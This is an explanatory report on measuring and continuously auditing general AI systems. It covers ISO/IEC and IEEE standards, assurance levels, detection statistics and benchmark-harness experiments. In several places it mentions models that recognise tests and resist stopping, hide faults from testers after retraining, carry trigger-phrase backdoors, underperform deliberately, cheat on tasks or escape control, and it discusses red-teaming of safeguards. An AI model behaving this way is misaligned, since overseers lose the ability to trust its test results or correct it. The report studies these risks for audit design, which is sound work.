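TS 25058 lists four things to test about each control function: whether it responds correctly to right and wrong instructions, how long it takes, how reliably it works when something else has failed, and how many operations the controller must perform. An auditor could press an assistant's pause button 1,000 times, sometimes after deliberately disconnecting the mail server. The auditor might then report that the assistant paused within 0.8 seconds in 999 trials and needed two clicks each time. The measurements use ordinary units, and the auditor could repeat them after every update with little effort. These tests are probably the easiest part of SC 42's publications on AI systems to use in a continuous audit of general AI.

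The measurements still need a threshold, which should depend on what the system can do. A stopping time of 0.8 seconds is excellent for an assistant that sends one email a minute, but an assistant that sends fifty a second will send forty more after somebody decides to stop it. ISO/IEC warns that some side effects of a change of state are irreversible, and an email sent to the wrong client is one of them. A faster model is therefore harder to control safely, even if its measured stopping time is the same.

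The first condition is harder to meet than the second. SC 42 advises designers to identify a system's states during development, but acknowledges that with deep learning "unidentified states can always exist", because nobody can determine all the possible outputs in advance. The assistant's control panel might show "drafting", "sending" and "paused", but it would have no indicator for telling one client about another's divorce. If the assistant began doing that, the operator would see "drafting" and have no reason to press the button.

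TS 8200 also has a clause on levels of controllability and another with requirements for continuous learning systems. IEEE 7009-2024 covers fail-safe design, which means designing a system to do as little harm as possible when it fails. IEEE planned for the standard to include procedures for measuring how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. A robot arm can usually fail safely by stopping, but a general assistant has no single equivalent, since stopping halfway through a bank transfer may be worse than finishing it.

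### Five groups and five levels of transparency

IEEE 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems, has the clearest numerical scale of any of these documents. IEEE (2022) published it in March 2022. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), written by several members of the standard's working group, explains the draft. The paper uses "autonomous" more loosely than SC 42 does, for any system that can make decisions itself in response to an input, with varying amounts of human intervention. This includes chatbots.

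The drafters observed that transparency means different things to different people. A frightened patient and an accident investigator, for example, need different information about a care robot. The drafters therefore chose five groups and gave each its own scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5, for the most that is achievable. The table describes the scales, based on the drafters' account of the draft.

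| Group | Where the scale starts | What higher levels add |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A user manual | An interactive visualisation, then answers to "why did you do that?" and "what would you do if…?" |
| The public and bystanders | A system that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else, and that identifies itself | Warnings, and information about the data it collects |
| Safety certifiers | Documents showing how the maker verified and validated the system | Source code, details of training data, and everything needed to repeat the tests |
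| Accident investigators | A recording device | A purpose-built log, then a log that follows a standard, then the reasons for high-level decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Evidence about how the company manages quality | Evidence of an ethical risk assessment |

At each level, the assessor decides whether the required property is demonstrably present, so a vague quality can be assessed through a series of yes-or-no questions. The numbers only show order, so level 4 is not twice as transparent as level 2. The groups are also independent, and an average across them would be meaningless.

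A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. Because this requires so little, Winfield and colleagues warn that it would be misleading to state only that a system complies. A proper statement gives the level for every group. They recommend using an ethical risk assessment to decide which levels a product needs, and demonstrate the approach on RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with a chatbot, cameras for eyes and an internet connection. The risk assessment showed that the toy kept no log of events, which would make accidents almost impossible to investigate. Before assessing the toy's transparency, they therefore assumed that its makers had added a recorder.

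### Scoring a general assistant

Suppose an assessor scores a general assistant that can write, program, search the web and send email. Its clear help pages earn it level 1 for users. It also answers "why did you do that?" fluently, as any modern chatbot can, although in 2021 the drafters considered such answers beyond the state of the art in robotics. A plausible answer isn't enough for level 3, because IEEE's definition of transparency requires information that is honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour. The assessor has no evidence that the assistant's explanations match whatever produced its actions, so the score for users stays at 1.

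The assistant identifies itself as an AI in conversation and in every email, so it gets level 1 for the public. It would get level 0 if its emails appeared to come from a human employee. The developer gives safety certifiers a technical specification and its test reports, but not the source code or training data, which is level 1. It logs every prompt, answer and tool use in its own format, which is level 2 for investigators. It can show lawyers a quality-management certificate, which is probably level 1. The full score, in the order of the table, is 1, 1, 1, 2, 1.

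Now suppose the developer replaces the model with a far more capable one that can run a software project for days or find security flaws in other companies' systems. If the developer updates the help pages, keeps the notices and the log, and supplies a new specification and new test reports, the score is still 1, 1, 1, 2, 1. A spam filter with similar documents, notices and logs could get the same score, because the score doesn't measure what a system can do, how often it is right or whether it is safe.

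A transparency standard doesn't need to measure capability, but capability still affects how people should use the score. A risk assessment of the new model should call for higher levels of transparency than before, especially for investigators, so a score that was adequate for the old assistant may be inadequate for the new one. After an update, a continuous audit would have to review the required levels as well as check the actual ones, and it would need new test reports for the certifiers' level.

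IEEE 7001's drafters deliberately excluded artificial general intelligence, expecting that IEEE could update the standard when necessary. The standard also excludes transparency between systems. That exclusion matters more now that an assistant may pass part of its work to other AI agents.

### Bias, certification and newer IEEE work

IEEE 7003-2024, on algorithmic bias, mainly sets out a process. Developers identify whom a system could treat unfairly, record their decisions about bias and keep evaluating the system as its data or use changes. An auditor can check these records after release, but the standard sets no common limit on how much results may differ between two groups of people. A suitable limit would be hard to set for a general assistant, which might rank job applicants for one customer and write bedtime stories for another.

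IEEE also runs CertifAIEd, a certification programme for AI systems. Its areas include transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy (IEEE Standards Association, *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*). An assessor examines the system against criteria, which makes CertifAIEd closer to a product certificate than ISO/IEC 42001 is. In the transparency specification, IEEE (2022) describes criteria that assessors can tailor to the case, with up to three levels of detail. Tailoring lets one programme cover both a hiring tool and a hospital robot, but the same mark can then stand for different criteria, as with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

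Newer IEEE work is closer to general AI but does not measure how general or capable a system is. IEEE's *PARs Under Development* lists IEEE 7014.1-2026, a recommended practice on the ethics of emulated empathy in general-purpose AI that acts as a partner to its user. IEEE is also developing P8000.1, a method for assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems, and the working group approved a first draft in April 2026. IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a project approved in November 2025, would set requirements for calling a system explainable and distinguish partly explainable systems from fully or strongly explainable ones.

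### Properties, scales and thresholds

In the table, "none published" means that the published summary, scope or preview contains no such rule.

| Document | Property measured | Scale | Threshold | Change after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25059 (2023; second edition in final draft) | More than forty qualities in the draft, including robustness and transparency | "Degree to which", without units | None published | Treats adaptability as a quality, with no simple good-to-bad scale |
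| ISO/IEC TS 25058 (2024; replacement in preparation) | The qualities in ISO/IEC 25059 | Chosen for each system; time and number of operations for control | Left to the developer | Checks on production data and tests on new data |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025) | Whatever the identified risks call for | Test results and coverage | None published | Links tests to stages of the life cycle; defines concept drift |
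| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 (2026 draft) | Whether the system meets its specification and purpose | Depends on the method: proof, simulation or evaluation | None published | Covers the stages of the life cycle |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 (in preparation) | Weaknesses that a red team finds | None published | None published | None published |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 (in preparation) | Quality and safety of text-to-text generative AI | Qualitative | No minimum number of prompts | None published |
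| ISO/IEC TR 42106 (July 2026) | Qualities graded by complexity and use | Possible levels of specification | Examines how target values could differ | Has a clause on complex adaptive systems |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) | Whether a controller can observe and direct the system | Levels of controllability | Two basic conditions | Has requirements for continuous learning systems |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Transparency to five groups | 0 to 5 for each group | Level 1 for at least one group | A new assessment, with levels set by risk |
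| IEEE 7003-2024 | How developers deal with bias | Mainly documented process | No common limit | Continued evaluation |
| IEEE 7009-2024 | Ability to fail safely | Weak to strong, in the project's scope | None published | None published |
| IEEE CertifAIEd (transparency specification, 2022) | Transparency; other parts of the programme cover accountability, bias and privacy | Up to three levels of criteria | Criteria tailored to the case | None published |

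## The theory of what an audit of general AI must measure

SC 42 and IEEE have named many properties of AI systems without saying how to quantify most of them. Before anyone can write the missing standards, someone has to decide which quantities an audit of general AI should measure. Metrologists, who study measurement, call such a quantity a measurand.

To time a kettle's boil-dry protection, a laboratory needs a defined quantity, in this case the number of seconds between the element running dry and the power going off. It also needs a procedure that another laboratory could repeat, a calibrated clock as a reference, and a stated uncertainty, such as plus or minus 0.1 seconds. According to *Reality Check* (2025), metrology provides the basis for estimating uncertainty from both random and systematic error. An AI model can answer the same prompt differently each time, which causes random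 error that more trials will reduce. If the auditor's prompts are unlike the ones customers type, the error is systematic, and running more of the same prompts won't reduce it.

Current methods of assessing AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that ordinary metrology can handle hardware quantities such as computing power, but that measuring behaviour such as scheming may be closer to psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits. Psychologists have no standard unit of intelligence, so they compare people with one another, and they have to argue that their test measures the trait at all.

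*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns against confusing what an evaluator cares about with the metric used as a proxy for it. For the email assistant, a client cares about confidentiality, and the metric might be the number of misdirected replies per 10,000. An assistant that sent every reply to the right person but mentioned another client's divorce in one of them would get a perfect score.

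### Seven candidates

The table applies the four requirements to seven things an audit of general AI might measure. "Elicitation" means the prompts, tools and effort testers use to bring out what a model can do.

| Measurand | Defined quantity | Repeatable procedure | Reference | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit of dangerous capability | The most harmful task the model can complete with the best elicitation | Only if a standard fixes the testers' skill, tools and time | A model known to have the capability | Large, because testers can miss abilities |
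| Behaviour across contexts | The rate of a stated failure over a stated range of uses | Yes, by sampling inputs and scoring outputs | Agreed examples for the scorers | Calculable for chance, but not for unrepresentative samples |
| Strength of safeguards | The effort a stated kind of attacker needs to get past them | Poor, because attackers learn from one another | Other systems attacked on the same terms | Large |
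| Ability to stop or correct the system | Stopping time and share of successful trials | Yes for stopping; less so for correcting | A clock and a count | Small for stopping |
| Security of the weights | The strongest attacker the defences would withstand | Partly, through authorised break-in attempts | Lists of required defences | Hard to state |
| The developer's own practices | The share of decisions that followed the written procedure | Yes, by sampling records | The written procedure | Calculable for records only |
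| Change since the last audit | The difference between old and new behaviour on a stated score | Yes, by giving both versions the same prompts | The audited version | Calculable |

An auditor can prove that a model has a dangerous capability by getting the model to use it once. Proving that a model lacks one is much harder, because the auditor would have to rule out every prompt, tool and trick that anyone might try. A standard could narrow the test to whether four specialists with a fixed budget can get the model to write a working attack on a given program within a month. Another team could repeat that test, but even if the specialists failed, an attacker with two months might succeed.

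A positive control would show how much a team's failure to find a capability means. The team tries the same procedure on a model known to have the capability and counts how often it finds it. If the team succeeds only half the time, failing to find the capability in a new model is weak evidence that the model lacks it. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report this success rate.

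An auditor would have to attack an AI system's safeguards together, because testing each one and multiplying the miss rates works only if the safeguards fail independently. If each of two filters misses one harmful request in 100, and they fail independently, the pair will miss one in 10,000. But if the developer built both filters from the same model, a trick that gets past one will probably get past the other, and the pair might miss nearly one in 100. Safety engineers call this a common mode failure. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) proposes using the concept to assess the guardrails on AI models.

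Stopping a system comes closest to meeting all four requirements, as the pause-button tests under TS 8200 showed. But those tests assume that the assistant doesn't resist, and a thousand successful trials are weak evidence about a model that can recognise a test. Correction is harder to measure than stopping because the developer has to show that retraining removed a fault rather than taught the model to hide it from the testers.

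The security of the weights has the opposite problem to the pause button. It matters a great deal, since a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, but auditors can't test it against the most capable attackers. An auditor can count the people able to copy the weights, or time how long the company takes to notice a staged theft. These measurements are useful, but they don't show whether the weights are safe from those attackers.

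Change since the last audit is the only candidate measure that comes with its own reference, the version the auditor examined. The developer has to keep that version running, or the auditor has to store its answers. The auditor can then measure how far the new version differs without knowing whether the old one was safe, so a finding of "no change" is no stronger evidence of safety than the original audit.

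### The model or its use

Most of these measurands treat safety as something an auditor can find by examining the AI and its developer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their example is a phishing email, which may read as an ordinary request to review a linked document before a deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write any emails.

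Safety engineers have similar doubts about judging a component apart from its use. McDermid and colleagues point out that the same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home, where it might hurt a frail resident, and in a factory, where the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff. The car-safety standard ISO 26262 lets engineers analyse a component before they know which vehicle it will go into. One of these researchers tried this with an electric motor, which might drive a single wheel or a whole axle, and reports that covering every arrangement was harder than analysing an actual car, and a general assistant has far more possible uses than a motor.

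Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should always refuse to make them. A short reply, *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts several of their points. But it argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either don't help.

Some capabilities also matter in almost any context. McDermid and colleagues compare the capability thresholds in Google DeepMind's safety framework, such as the ability to automate cyberattacks, with what aircraft engineers call particular risks. An engine that bursts can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once, so engineers study that event separately. McDermid and colleagues add that, from a traditional safety engineering viewpoint, nobody can judge the actual risk outside an application.

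Much of the disagreement depends on how much of the harmful work the model does itself. The phishing argument assumes that the attacker builds the web page and the model only writes the letter. But a model that can research the victim, write the letter, take over the account and cover its tracks has most of the context. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want red teams to look for this kind of ability, to give early warning to the people who build defences, but they would not use the results to judge whether the model is safe.

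An audit needs to measure capability for each version of the model and behaviour for each important use. A well-supported finding that a model cannot do something dangerous in any realistic setting would rule out that danger across many uses. McDermid and colleagues describe this as one of several building blocks for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. As models become more capable, developers will be able to rely on inability less often and will have to argue that their controls work. Those controls can differ between products.

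### Access and confidence

How well an auditor can measure any of this depends on what the company lets the auditor see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits of whole companies, covering four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- unintended behaviour, from deleting important files to escaping human control;
- information security, including theft of the weights or of users' data;
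- emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on an AI.

When checked against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents, the categories covered every incident except those involving systems that were not frontier AI or harm that was not very significant. By design, they exclude slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because AI does the work.

The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how much confidence the audit supports, so an audit at a high AAL could still find that a company's safeguards are very poor. The costs in the table are the proposal's own rough estimates.

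| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can use | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions through an API, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
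| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; versions without safeguards; samples of training logs; incident records; staff across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, data, decisions and safety communications; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
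| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware inspections; unannounced visits by independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026. They guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

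Even the lowest level, AAL-1, requires more technical evidence than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which auditors can grant without testing a model. But Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions wouldn't count an AAL-1 engagement as an audit, because the auditors rely so heavily on what the company tells them.

Access to one model may not be enough either. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for mistaking a sound finding about one part for a finding about the whole. An auditor might examine the company's public assistant and miss an internal version with wider permissions. Components that are safe alone might be unsafe in combination, as when a harmless chatbot gains tools and works unsupervised for hours. The public service might be secure while the servers that hold the weights are not. The auditor might also test a setup that the company later changes,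 as happened with the email assistant in March.

### When a conclusion lapses

Under the proposal, every certificate would list the conditions under which it is valid, like the January certificate in the email example, and define what counts as a material change, one large enough to require a new assessment. After such a change, the certificate would automatically be suspended, in part or in full, until an auditor had reviewed it. The alternative is a certificate with a short expiry date.

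The definition of "material" is the weak point. If every edit to a system prompt counted, correcting a spelling mistake would make the email assistant's certificate lapse. The company might have judged the March update immaterial if it could decide for itself. Financial auditors have agreed on thresholds for which errors in a set of accounts matter. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors have no such consensus, for instance on how large a gain in capability should trigger recertification.

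They also propose matching the timing of checks to the speed at which things change:

- **Periodic deep review**, once or twice a year, covers slow-moving matters such as governance, safety culture and security.
- **Event-triggered review** follows a training run, a new release or a serious incident.
- **Automated monitoring** runs all the time and covers the model's behaviour through its API, its configuration and the way people use it.

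For the developer that releases a model every month, this would mean one or two deep reviews a year, twelve release reviews, and monitoring in between. The deep reviews would cover the developer's practices and the security of the weights. Each release would need tests of capability and safeguards, because a new model can differ in either. Software could track the model's behaviour and any changes to the model from day to day, and test the pause button after every update. A lead auditor would have to combine the results, since an unusual pattern in the monitoring data might mean little until someone learned from the staff that a filter had been switched off.

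### Continuous auditing before AI

Automated monitoring has a longer history in accounting. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018; first published in 1991) describes a system that AT&T Bell Laboratories developed for its internal auditors, who had to audit large computer systems that processed business in real time and left no paper records. The Continuous Process Auditing System drew key figures from those systems onto a workstation, where an auditor could examine them interactively.

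*Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* (Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki, 2022) traces continuous auditing to a 1989 paper by Groomer and Murthy. It also quotes a 1999 definition from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, under which independent auditors give written assurance in a series of reports issued at the same time as the events in question or shortly afterwards.

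Minkkinen and colleagues define continuous auditing of AI more narrowly, as a nearly real-time electronic system that supports auditors by automatically checking an AI system against relevant norms and standards. They left "principles" out of the definition because a principle can't be audited continuously until someone turns it into a norm or standard. They scored existing AI audit tools and frameworks on six criteria, including automation, data collection and criteria fixed in advance, and found few directly suitable for continuous auditing. Their definition covers roughly what Brundage and colleagues assign to automated monitoring and excludes the reviews of governance and releases, which people do.

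Payments are easier to audit automatically than an AI assistant's replies, because a program can compare a payment with an invoice and flag any difference in the amounts. A reply to a client has no such record to check against. Somebody has to decide what a good reply would have been, or build a second system to judge it, and that system can be wrong too.

Minkkinen and colleagues expected continuous auditing to suit a company's internal auditors first, because it requires constant access to the system. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that such a team can have some independence if it reports directly to the board and is separate from senior management. Its job is to evaluate whether the company's risk management works. Schuett also warns that senior management can capture the team and that its value depends on its members' ability. An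 outside auditor is more independent but usually sees less. Internal auditors could run the monitoring while an outside auditor inspects their methods and receives the same raw data.

### What a clean result proves

A test that finds no failures only puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. Suppose an auditor checks 3,000 independent replies from the email assistant and finds none misdirected. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% for a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 trials. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. At that rate, the assistant would still misdirect about 1,000 replies in a million.

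A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. After n trials without a failure, it puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/n. Drug regulators use it for side effects that didn't appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million, the auditor would need about three million clean trials. If the developer releases a new model in February, the auditor can count the January trials towards the new limit only by showing that the relevant behaviour hasn't changed.

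The rule also depends on the auditor noticing failures. When a drug trial finds no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the auditor's staff recognise only half of all misdirected replies, the limit after 3,000 clean checks is about 0.2%, twice the figure the rule gives.

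Another common weakness is that test prompts are not independent. Testers often write a few hundred basic prompts and produce variations on each. A model that handles one variation well will probably handle the others well, so later variations add less information. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per prompt and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten variations and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 1,580 independent ones. With 25 variations, the equivalent falls to about 880, and the limit rises to roughly 0.34%. Kaur treats these figures as approximations and recommends a fuller statistical model when the correlation matters.

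Even a correctly calculated limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The test prompts might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with. Sampling the assistant's actual correspondence largely avoids this problem for ordinary use, which is a strong argument for continuous auditing. Sampling works less well for rare attacks, because a random sample may contain none.

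The number of trials an audit needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and who regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means half that, 915 trials without a failure justify release. If the unsafe rate is 0.1%, the regulator needs 9,204 such trials, and if it is 0.01%, 92,097. Kaur concludes that existing test sets are adequate for common failures but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. If no practical test could certify a category, the developer should say so and state what other evidence it relies on.

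Skilled red teams can do better than a fixed list of prompts if they can tell dangerous models from safe ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns together provide slightly less evidence of safety than the single failure in the first case. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't prove that a test is good. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attacker chooses each prompt based on the last answer.

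### False alarms and late alarms

A continuous audit repeats its tests, so false alarms accumulate. Suppose an auditor tests the assistant for changes every week, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes all year and the weekly results are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%, and the auditor should expect two or three. Staff who investigate several alarms and find nothing may stop taking them seriously.

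The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the 52 weeks, allowing each test a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. The chance of a false alarm over the whole year is then at most 5%, but real changes take longer to find. If the test results follow a normal distribution, the stricter test has only about a 27% chance each week of catching a change that the original test would catch 80% of the time. The average wait to detect that change rises from 1.25 weeks to nearly four.

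Part of the trouble is that each weekly test throws away the evidence from earlier weeks. A sequential test keeps it. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed one for auditors who can use a model only through an API. It works like a series of bets with imaginary money:

1. The auditor starts with $1 and sends the same prompt to the audited version and the current one.
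2. A scoring program gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, for example for how toxic it is.
3. A small neural network, trained only on earlier scores, determines how the auditor bets on the difference between the two new scores.
4. The auditor's money grows if the bet wins and shrinks if it loses.
5. The network learns from the new scores, and the auditor repeats the process.

If the model hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the auditor cannot expect to make money. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to 5%. An auditor who raises the alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often they check the results. If the model has changed, the network can learn to win. Seventeen wins in a row, each increasing the auditor's money by 20%, would be enough to pass $20.

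Richter and colleagues tried this on three small open models, after training them further to remove their safety behaviour. For one of them, Llama 3, the test detected nearly 80% of even the least altered versions within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. False alarms stayed below 5%. In another experiment, the test distinguished two models' translations in nearly every run after 100 samples.

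The auditor can also set a tolerance, so that small differences don't raise an alarm. For a strict tolerance, Richter and colleagues used the difference produced by changing only how randomly the same model chooses its words. This would be one way to define a material change numerically, although a standards committee would still have to choose the behaviour and the tolerance.

The method has two serious limits. It can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a trigger phrase brings out. It also needs a way to score the behaviour, and nobody has a reliable one for deception or for deliberate underperformance on tests. Richter and colleagues suggest using it as a cheap screen to decide when a fuller evaluation is worthwhile. A false alarm would then lead only to some extra testing for the developer, and the certificate could stay in force until the results came in.

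Statisticians have designed a related monitor, the change detector, for systems that may change at any time. An auditor who had bet for months on an unchanged model might have lost most of the dollar and would have to win it back before raising the alarm. A change detector avoids this by giving weight to possible starting points throughout the period. *E-detectors* (2022) describes detectors that guarantee a minimum average run length, which is the average time between false alarms. Part 4 of ISO's *Control charts* series already covers an older method, explaining how to subtract a target value from each observation, keep a running total of the differences, and calculate the average run length. A committee writing a standard for continuous AI audits could adopt much of this statistical work.

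With every such method, reducing false alarms increases the delay in detecting a change. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) gives the best possible delay as roughly proportional to log(1/α)/D, where 1/α is the required run length (the average time between false alarms) and D measures how strongly each observation distinguishes the new behaviour from the old. Some methods instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) says often makes the delay longer.

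Suppose an update raises the email assistant's rate of misdirected replies from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. An auditor checks every reply, recognises every mistake and accepts one false alarm per million replies. By this formula, even an ideal detector would need about 9,800 replies to detect the change, and about ten replies would go to the wrong client before then. Accepting only one false alarm per ten million replies would raise the delay to about 11,500 replies. If the auditor kept the original false-alarm rate but checked only a random tenth of the replies, nearly 100 would go to the wrong client before the alarm. To catch the fault before it harms any client, the auditor would have to test the update before its release.

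## Experiments on whether the measurements can be trusted

Testing an update before release helps only if the test scores mean what the auditor thinks. Researchers can check this by keeping the AI model the same and changing the test. They might give the model different software to work with, replace some of the tasks or have a second team repeat the testing. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, scores changed a lot even though the model was the same.

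### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so the player must discover both the rules and the goal. Its maker, ARC Prize, had about 500 members of the public try the games before launch, and people could solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model scores highly by finishing levels in few actions compared with that baseline.

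In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it needed a special test setup to do so and scored 70.3% on the standard one. ARC Prize had already found a similar gap for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. Changing the setup raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by almost 30 percentage points, far more than the 7.6 points it gained over GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup.

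Engineers call this surrounding software a harness. It shows the model each frame of the game, passes the model's moves back to the game, and controls how much earlier play the model can see. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed why memory matters. OpenAI ran an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games in two setups. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting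 them, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of GPT-6 Astra later confirmed that the setup matters.

ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning GPT-6 Astra did before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
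| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Two auditors could honestly report scores of 17.5% and 99.9% for this model. Reasoning effort hardly affects the score on the adapted setup but changes it by a factor of more than three on the standard setup, and the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. An auditor who tried only one or two effort levels could easily have missed this.

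The gap isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, against an official score of 30.16%. Strands was advertising a product, and at some point a result like this becomes a score for the harness rather than the model. ARC Prize made that distinction for a third setup, in which GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own code. It treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such help.

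In reply to OpenAI's July results, ARC Prize told The Decoder that official scores use a standardised approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings that its products use. Each approach suits a different kind of audit. An auditor comparing two developers' models needs the same conditions for both. An auditor looking for the upper limit of a dangerous capability should use the strongest setup available, because a determined attacker would. An audit of the email assistant should use the assistant's own setup, including its memory and connected mailbox.

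Once a standard has settled which of these it is for, two auditors could agree on an ARC-AGI-3 score only if it also fixed:

- the model version and its reasoning effort;
- what the model keeps between moves, and what happens when the history becomes too long;
- the tools it can use;
- the limits on actions, text and money;
- the set of games, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but only 7.8% in the official result;
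- the number of runs, and whether the auditor reports the best or the average.

ARC Prize describes 99.9% as the best score it observed, and that score comes from one of six levels of effort.

Even perfect agreement on the score would not settle what it means. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but does not claim that the model is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do.

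### How METR measures a time horizon

A percentage on a set of games says little about what a model could do for an employer or a criminal. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that also assessed research at Anthropic in November 2026, tries to express ability in more familiar terms. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

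1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as possible. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and rescore them.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and reads off the time at which the chance is 50%.

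The curve can be written as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon, and β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. If a model has a horizon of four hours and β is 1, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on one-hour tasks, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about two and a half minutes.

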